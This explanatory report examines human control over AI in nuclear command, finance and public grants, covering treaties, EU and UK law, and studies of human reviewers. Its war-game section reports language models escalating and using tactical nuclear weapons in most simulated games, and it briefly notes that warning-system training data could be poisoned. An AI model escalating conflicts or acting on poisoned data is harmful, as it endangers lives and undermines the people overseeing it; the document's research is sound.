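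### Petrov and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands, and he broke protocol by refusing to report a confirmed attack. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* credits him with preventing a nuclear strike. That claim may be too strong, since his superiors would still have had to order a strike, but Petrov believed nobody would have contradicted his report.

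Petrov assessed missile warnings and had no power to launch anything. If a program had done his job and passed on the alarm, a human would still have made the launch decision. That would have satisfied a commitment that covers only that decision.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and officials, whose accounts David Hoffman collected in *The Dead Hand* (2009). By these accounts, the leadership would activate Perimeter in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the general staff was lost, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

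Contrary to popular belief, Perimeter therefore probably would not have fired by itself. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service, but it isn't publicly known how much of it now depends on its crew.

### What the promises cover

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects government statements. The table lists the main American texts alongside the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

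| Text | Key wording | Stages it clearly covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | People must stay involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Every critical step, including warning and assessment |
| Joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The order |
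| U.S. Congress, section 1638 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution, and checking that orders are genuine |
| UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | The whole system |
| US report to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Advice to the president, and execution |

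The American policy of 2022 is much broader than the statement with China because the word "informing" extends it to the stage at which Petrov worked. Britain and France made the same commitment that year in a joint paper with the United States.

The Trump administration's May 2026 version of the commitment applies "in all cases" but drops the phrase "all actions critical to". The new wording arguably allows one program to filter the warnings, a second to combine them and a third to write a summary that a general reads to the president, because a human is still in the loop for informing the president. The 2022 wording would require a person at each critical step. The administration may not have intended any change, and the Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation of the old one.

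None of these texts would be easy to enforce. A president can replace a posture review, the statement with Xi is not a treaty, and section 1638 states American policy but provides for no penalties or inspections.

Russia told the 2026 treaty conference that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. It has opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. China, India and Pakistan have endorsed human control in some form. The fact sheet lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea, and notes that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations.

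### Why nuclear powers opposed the UN resolution

Mexico proposed resolution 80/23, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Singapore research institute RSIS reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, although most of them say they already meet its central demand.

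In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and in the next sentence repeated their own commitment to human control. The objection is partly fair, because the resolution mentions benefits only for verifying and promoting disarmament, and not the possibility that AI might prevent a false alarm. But this seems a weak reason to vote against the resolution.

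The resolution would also have asked more of them, since it urges nuclear powers to publish policies "operationalizing" human control, rule out systems that start launch decisions autonomously, and tell international forums how they implement this, as far as national security allows. RSIS suggests that they wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, which fits the vote better than their stated reason does.

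Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan thought the text overlooked both some risks of AI outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states manage their forces. American opposition also reflects a wider dislike of UN involvement. In its *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The country had supported a similar resolution a year earlier (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

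### The position in late 2026

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

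Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because a person who starts a program is involved in whatever it does next, even without controlling it. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure it. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. India had told the UN in October that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" (quoted in News India Times'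 *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

### What software can settle before the president decides

Suppose a president is told that an attack is under way and has six minutes to decide how to respond. A program has rated the warning 97% certain, discarded two radar readings that did not fit, and ranked three possible responses, all of them nuclear strikes. She makes the final decision, as all the promises require, but she does not know about the discarded readings, and nobody has offered her the option of waiting. Because of automation bias, she would need unusual confidence to overrule the program's rating.

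Commanders already describe conventional war in similar terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He also said that AI tools had cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments. Arab News notes that the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike, so the strike is weak evidence of the dangers of relying on AI.

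Supporters of decision aids have a serious case. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and software that recognises a broken sensor could prevent others. Faster analysis could also leave more time to think. For example, if a missile will land in 30 minutes, and it takes 8 minutes to assess the warning and 10 to send and execute an order, the president has 12 minutes to decide. Software that cuts the assessment to 3 minutes would give her 17.

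She could lose those five minutes if a rival deployed missiles that arrive five minutes sooner, or if her own military filled the time with another briefing. The deadline depends on policy as well as technology. It exists because she may want to launch before the incoming missiles land, but a country whose submarines would survive an attack can choose to wait. Deciding in advance to wait would give her much more time than any software could.

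Greater trust in a warning system can also cancel out the benefit of better accuracy. Suppose an old system produces ten serious false alarms over several decades, and officers wrongly confirm 1% of such alarms. A new system produces only one, but it has been right so often that officers would confirm a false alarm from it 10% of the time. The expected number of wrongly confirmed attacks is 0.1 in both cases. The new system reduces the risk only if officers stay sceptical of it, which is hard when it is nearly always right.

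RSIS also points out that there is little real data for training or testing such systems. There has never been a large missile attack to learn from, so developers must rely on simulations, and a system that does well in those may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the system ignores certain threats.

Some states may also see an advantage in removing people from launch decisions. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The basic logic is old. An enemy may doubt that a leader would retaliate and bring about the destruction of her own country, but it can't count on fear to stop a machine. The same machine would also retaliate after a false alarm, such as when sensors mistake sunlight on clouds for missiles.

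### Language models in war games

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested how language models behave when they play the leaders themselves. In each game, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

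Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against military targets in battle, appeared in 20 of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to give in or withdraw.

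The 95% rate is a poor guide to what would happen in a real command centre. The models had only the information the game gave them about the situation, their choices had no real consequences, and they may have been imitating the thrillers and strategy books in their training data. A designer can also raise or lower the rate by changing the scenario or the list of moves. The sample was small, at 21 games between three models, and no humans played the same games for comparison.

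The games also put models in command of missiles, a job that no government proposes to give to AI. A language model is more likely to summarise intelligence for an officer. A more useful experiment would give officers realistic false alarms, provide half of the officers with an AI summary, and count how often each group confirmed an attack. Still, Payne's results are a good reason not to assume that a model asked for advice in a crisis will tend to advise caution.

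### Who could check a secret system

A country can use satellites to count a rival's missile silos, but not to check what the rival's warning software does. An inspector would need the code and proof that the warning system was running that same code. No nuclear power is likely to provide this, since a rival who knew how the software worked could learn to fool it.

Checks inside each country are more realistic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems with AI in mind. A state could do this alone and in secret. Cleared inspectors could compare the running software with the approved version, a check that Knight Capital lacked. They could also test the system with staged false alarms, and confirm that officers still see the raw sensor readings and that the system does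 nothing if nobody responds.

Reviewing a decision afterwards, as the court did with the humanities grants, would be of little use after a nuclear war. But investigators can review exercises and false alarms while there is still time to act on what they find. If Petrov's warning system had recorded why it rated the five missiles as real, investigators could have used that record to find the same fault elsewhere.

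*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would confirm who was responsible, whether anyone had weighed the likely harm, and what the targets were. Because a written notice is easy to fake, committee members could also question the people who reviewed the weapon in closed session. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal's enforcement is untested.

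They also compared six oversight bodies, in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and India, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that let these committees see classified material often bar them from examining particular operations still under way. India's defence committee has no statutory right to classified operational briefings.

The proposal would need a different trigger for nuclear command. It covers systems that can act without a person approving each operation, so a program that only advises the president would fall outside it, even if she always took the advice. A better trigger would be any software change that affects which warnings reach her, which options she sees or how long she has to decide. Such changes take years to develop, so telling a committee about them would not delay a response to an attack.

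The US Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a defence bill for 2027 that would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and military AI into law. It would specify standards for human judgement and create a central repository for incident reports. The bill was still unresolved in mid-November 2026, when Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). The committee's summary does not specify whether the repository would include false alarms in nuclear warning systems, or whether members of Congress could read the reports.

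## Which laws give a right to explanation, human review or appeal

Some civilian laws on algorithms give rights to the people a decision affects. In the EU, a refused borrower can demand reasons from the bank and sue if it gives none. Other laws impose duties that a firm owes to its supervisor, which can fine the firm for using software carelessly but may do nothing for the customers who lost money. Investment and strategic decisions are mostly covered only by the second kind of law. A Pentagon register of AI incidents, if one were created, would have a similar limit. Congress might learn about a bad decision, but the people it harmed could not use the register to have it changed.

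### Automated decisions under EU privacy law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. A bank may still automate a loan decision if the contract makes this necessary, the applicant explicitly consents, or EU or national law allows it. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can have a person intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the applicant can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

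In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, the bank would have had to explain a score it did not understand, while SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would not have had to.

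The court set out what counts as an adequate explanation in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know which procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few customers could understand it, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. For example, an applicant might score 540, below the pass mark of 600, because the agency's records show three changes of address in two years. If the agency explains that one change would have given a score of 620, an applicant who moved only once knows which record to correct.

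An agency that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

A lender can avoid Article 22 by having an employee decide, although under guidance from European data protection authorities that employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. This matters less for borrowers under a newer consumer credit directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

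### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates many systems by their purpose. Its heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, including those in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. This is a design requirement, so someone who is refused a loan cannot use it to make the overseer reconsider the decision.

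Article 86 gives the borrower a right of their own. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a human made on the basis of the system's output. But it provides no human review and no way to have the decision changed, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to explanation.

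The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a firm cannot take a system off the high-risk list just by involving a human, because that does not change what the system is for. A maker can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. For example, software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits can be exempt, provided the official still reviews the relevant information. Software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud cannot be exempt, even if an official investigates every flag, because the flag alone can delay a payment.

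By that reasoning, if the list included selling shares, the fund's tool for warning Norwegian analysts about companies would influence decisions strongly enough to count.

### When the AI Act's rights begin

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of this. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

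The EU did not postpone Article 86, so people have formally had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, the date that the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave Austrian consumers. But the EU did postpone Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, and the wording supports two readings of how this affects Article 86. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027 and owes nobody an explanation before then. A borrower could reply that Article 86 refers to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

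The gap is larger for older systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system in use before the deadline comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could keep using it for years without meeting the new requirements. This gives firms a reason to deploy systems before the deadline and avoid significant improvements afterwards.

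### Why investment and strategy mostly fall outside

When a pension fund sells its shares in a mining company, the GDPR gives the company no rights, because the regulation protects only natural persons. The pensioners and miners are natural persons, but the sale is not a decision about any one of them, and the fund probably did not use their personal data when deciding to sell.

The AI Act does not help either, because its exhaustive list of high-risk uses does not include choosing investments. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that assesses only companies is not high-risk under the entries that refer to natural persons. This applies even when a bank checks the credit of an owner who is backing a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

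Some services for individual investors also fall outside this high-risk category. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, includes scoring people for consumer loans and mortgages, but excludes software that assesses whether a product suits a customer and software that decides whether to lend clients money against their existing shares. A program that recommends a risky fund to a retired teacher is therefore not high-risk on this ground. If it invested her savings by itself, using her personal data, Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply.

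The list does not cover AI used for corporate strategy unless it is used to make decisions about particular people. If a mining company's board uses AI to decide whether to close a mine, that use is not high-risk, even though 500 people may lose their jobs. If the company keeps half the mine open and uses AI to choose which 250 workers to dismiss, the list covers that use as an employment system. The dismissed workers could then ask why they were selected, but not why the AI recommended closing half the mine.

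A European counterpart of the cancelled American humanities grants would probably fall outside the list as well. The list covers essential public assistance, which the draft guidelines describe as benefits and services that people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living, such as unemployment benefits, social housing and healthcare. A grant to write a book hardly fits that description. A scholar who lost such a grant might be able to rely on Article 22, but a museum could not. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to software in nuclear command.

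A law-firm briefing on Mondaq concludes that fund managers do not fall under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules merely because they use AI to inform investments. Article 50 is the provision most likely to affect them. It requires a firm, for example, to tell customers when they are chatting with an AI system, but that notice doesn't explain why a fund lost money.

### What supervisors ask

Financial supervisors have much more access than customers do. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, IOSCO's toolkit suggests that supervisors judge an AI system by how complex it is, whether a person would notice and fix a failure before it did harm, and how badly a failure could hurt clients, the market or the firm.

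The factors can conflict. A large language model that drafts notes for one analyst is complex and hard to predict, but she can read its work before anyone acts on it, and a mistake affects one decision. A much simpler model that trades for a large bank is easier to understand but could do far more damage overnight. IOSCO also expects supervisors to be stricter with very large institutions, even over low-risk uses, and to look for cases where many firms depend on the same supplier, which a customer could not discover by asking for an explanation of their own case.

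Supervisors can ask whether a firm has the staff and knowledge to test and monitor the system, whether its data are good, and whether the person overseeing it understands its design and limits. They can also consider whether clients have an effective way to get redress, which the toolkit uses as one measure of how serious a failure would be. The toolkit itself does not give clients any redress.

### Named managers in the United Kingdom

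In Britain, banks, and since 2019 most other financial firms, must assign responsibilities to named senior managers whom the regulator has approved. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority can penalise the manager if it proves that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

In October 2026 the FCA published examples of how firms govern AI. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who could challenge them, and adding controls later left gaps in accountability, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Others relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them. One firm had to redesign a product when the model it used was retired.

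The FCA followed this on 24 November with guidance on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions "at speed and scale". The firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they built the agent or bought it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that they must be able to show that they understand how autonomous the agent is and can control it in real time and under stress. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals and prosecute.

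David Rundle complains in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects. He has a point, because "reasonable steps" does not specify how many past crises a manager should test a trading agent on, or how often to repeat the tests. A fixed number would soon be out of date, though, and firms could meet it without thinking. The FCA could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a few worked cases in which it judged a manager's steps insufficient.

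The regulator told parliament in October that it was not seeking new powers over AI. The Legal 500 reports that it plans to apply its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Such reports could reveal errors that customers would never notice, such as a mistaken order placed by an AI agent and blocked by another system.

These duties give British consumers some help. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains that the FCA wants them to understand when a firm is using AI, what the AI does, its limits and what they can do if something goes wrong. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award compensation without a court case. But a mining company whose shares a fund sells is not the fund's customer, so it cannot use this route.

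### Duties under EU fund law and American law

Under EU fund law, a licensed manager that delegates work to another firm remains liable to the fund's investors. The briefing on Mondaq takes the same view of AI, saying that the manager keeps both the discretion over investments and the liability for misusing that discretion. This avoids a dispute about whether software can be at fault.

In 2023 the American SEC proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics". It would have required advisers and brokers to remove or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that guides investors. One target was apps that encourage customers to trade more because the firm earns money from each trade. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

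A law firm predicts in an article on Mondaq that the SEC will rely instead on the duty of care that advisers owe their clients. Examiners would ask whether the adviser understood, tested and supervised the tool, and whether staff knew when to ignore it. The SEC has not adopted this approach as a rule, but its case against Two Sigma shows that it can use advisers' general duties to punish poor control of models.

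The duty is less useful to clients who want to sue. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that clients cannot claim damages under the federal law on investment advisers. Under that law, they can only ask a court to cancel the advisory contract and return what they paid under it. They may have other claims under state law.

Since 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have had guidance on model risk that advises American banks to have models tested by informed people who did not build them and who have enough influence to get the models changed. The advice is sensible for any firm that trades by model, but the guidance is for banks, not hedge fund firms like Two Sigma, and a bank's customers cannot enforce it.

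### American agencies' high-impact AI

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI, on 3 April 2025, the day after DOGE sent most of its letters cancelling humanities grants. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or their access to government programmes. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the people who oversee them and, where appropriate, offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive the requirements.

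ChatGPT's labels would probably have qualified as high-impact, since a "yes" was enough to end a grant. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 with similar protections, which evidently did not stop DOGE. Both memoranda are White House instructions to agencies, and a scholar would find it hard to sue over a breach. The protections therefore depend on whether the White House wants its officials to comply, and it is least likely to want that when it ordered the cuts itself.

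### What a claimant has to prove

A saver who gets no explanation from a fund can still sue for losses, but she usually has to prove that the manager was at fault, that she lost money and that the fault caused the loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a firm's fault had caused what its AI did, unless the firm proved otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect lawmakers to agree on it.

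Suppose a fund manager never tests its model on falling markets. The market then falls 5% and the fund falls 8%, so a saver with €50,000 loses €4,000, which is €1,500 more than if the fund had matched the market. To recover the €1,500, she must show that proper tests would have led the manager to change the model and that the changed model would have lost less. The manager has all the records she would need, and the case could cost her far more than €1,500.

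The directive would have given her only limited help. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and the fund's model is not one. For other systems, a court would have presumed the causal link only if it considered the link excessively difficult to prove. It also did not cover claims for breach of contract.

The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The fund briefing on Mondaq lists these rules among the sources of liability for AI in funds, but they only compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data. They don't cover a fall in the value of an investment, so the saver has to rely on ordinary national law.

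### Four people under these rules

The table compares a borrower and a saver in the EU, a company whose shares an EU fund sells, and an American scholar.

| | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower refused a consumer loan | The lender must report the refusal and, if it used one, the automated assessment. | Yes, in terms the borrower can understand. | Yes, on request. | Contest the decision, complain to a regulator or sue. |
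| Saver in an AI-run fund | The fund's documents describe its strategy, but not each trade. | None for particular trades. | None. | Withdraw the money, complain to the manager or sue and prove fault. |
| Company whose shares the fund sells | None. | None. | None. | Ask the fund to reconsider. |
| Scholar whose federal grant ends | Grant regulations in 2025 required written notice. | The notice should give them, but DOGE's letters were generic. | Where the agency considers it appropriate. | Sue under the Constitution, the grant agreement or administrative law. |

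A person refused a €5,000 loan has more rights than a company in which a fund has just sold a €50 million stake. EU law gives the borrower an explanation because a faulty score can shut an individual out of ordinary life, whereas a company can usually find another shareholder and has lawyers. The amount at stake does not explain the difference. Neither does the fact that the company had no right to keep its shareholder, because the borrower had no right to a loan either. The Commission's draft guidelines state explicitly that putting credit scoring on the list does not create such a right.

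### Should companies have a right to reasons?

The main argument for giving companies such rights is that, like the clothing manufacturer in the Norwegian example, they can correct errors nobody else would notice. If several investors buy their data from the same supplier, one uncorrected mistake could lead all of them to sell. A duty to give reasons would also make managers find out why a decision was made, which some may not know.

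Investors reasonably fear that explanations would give away their methods. A single explanation reveals little, but a rival who collected 500 could work out much of what drives a model's decisions. Advance notice would also be expensive. If a fund announced that it was about to sell a €50 million stake and the price fell by 3% before the sale, its savers would lose €1.5 million. Investors have also always been free to sell on a hunch. If only those who use software had to give reasons, managers could have an employee sign each order and call it a human decision.

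As with Norway's fund, the risk of affecting the price justifies silence before a sale but not afterwards. Protecting the method remains a problem after the sale, although the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment suggests that showing it only to a court or regulator would partly solve this. The freedom to sell without giving reasons is a strong argument for a private investor but a weaker one for a state fund, because people generally expect public bodies to justify what they do.

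A right to human review would add little in any of these cases. The fund cannot take back shares it has sold, so a reviewer who found a mistake could only recommend buying them again at the current price.

The EU's existing rules for credit rating agencies are a better model. Before an agency publishes a company's rating, it must give the company at least a full working day to point out factual errors. The company cannot veto the rating, and investors who use it can still buy or sell without explaining why. Lawmakers could extend this rule to suppliers whose software sends investors accusations of fraud or forced labour. Much as with SCHUFA's scores, the duty would fall on the firm that produced the assessment, which can correct it more easily than each investor who relied on it. An accusation can be urgent, so the supplier might have to warn its clients first and contact the company the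 same day. The duty would not cover an investor that builds its own tool, as Norway's fund has done, unless the law also required large investors to check such accusations with the company after selling.

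## Whether human reviewers and explanations catch bad decisions

Laws that require human review or an explanation rely on people noticing when an AI system is wrong. Researchers have tested whether loan officers, recruiters, judges and doctors can do this. People catch some mistakes, especially when they have information the system lacks, but they also accept bad advice and overrule good advice.

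### What a reviewer needs

Suppose one employee of a fund manager reviews 200 AI warnings about companies every day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 2.4 minutes per warning. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she can do only 40 and has to skip the other 160.

Suppose a reviewer has time to check 40 of a tool's 200 warnings, and 20 of the 200 are wrong. If she picks 40 at random, she will check four of the wrong ones on average. But suppose past mistakes show that the tool often confuses companies with similar names, and that 40 of today's warnings, including 12 of the wrong ones, concern such companies. If she checks those 40 instead, she will examine three times as many wrong warnings in the same time.

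A record of where an AI system errs can help reviewers as much as extra staff. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that review takes less effort when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For 200 warnings, that would mean 78 checks for the first system and 59 for the second.

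The reviewer also needs her own information in addition to the tool's summary. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy found that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If the reviewer's judgment and the tool's output are both based on the same newspaper article, her agreement adds no independent evidence.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as AI takes over more of a task, reviewers lose hands-on skill at it and become less able to spot errors. Regular practice without the AI could counter this.

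Finally, the reviewer needs authority to override the system without being penalised for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overrides should not harm a reviewer's career. If her bonus depends on clearing 200 warnings a day, she loses money whenever she takes the time to check one carefully.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better. The second difference was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23).

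People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

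Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, but it has since reappeared in studies of generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors are likely. The −0.35 figure is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

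This is a serious problem for anyone who expects human review to make a good system more accurate, but it doesn't show that firms should remove the reviewer. To choose the better of the two, a firm would have to know in advance whether the human or the AI makes better decisions. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that each year a reviewer wrongly overrules an AI 20 times, at a cost of $10,000 each time, but has an even chance of stopping one $5 million mistake. She makes the decisions less accurate but saves the firm an average of $2.3 million a year.

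### What happens when professionals review AI advice

A Chinese lender provides some of the best recent evidence from real financial decisions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 small-business loans that 24 loan officers approved in 2024. For each application, an AI model recommended whether to lend, how much and on what terms. An officer then interviewed the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision.

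The loans earned 13,153 yuan on average, 8.6% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan they would have earned if the lender had followed the AI. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. They added the most profit when they used information that was hard to put into a model, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower was in a lawsuit. They added less during the busiest hours, around national holidays, with borrowers from their own home town, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

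The 8.6% estimate may be biased in the officers' favor. They approved credit lines 27% larger than the AI recommended, and the researchers assumed that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the smaller loans. If larger loans cause more defaults, the AI's terms would have done better than estimated.

In July 2024 the lender began explicitly judging officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, the officers' own information added more profit. Personal ties did less damage, but tiredness and distrust of the algorithm did more damage.

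Human review did much less good in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on their model might lead them to discriminate.

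The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, and the discriminatory model shifted their choices against women and Italians. But even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed it too rarely to benefit from its accuracy, and earned no more with AI than without it. Only a few euros were at stake, so people might take more care when filling a real job.

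Evidence from the courts is weaker. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the judges were right to reject the other 30%. The review also cites an analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias.

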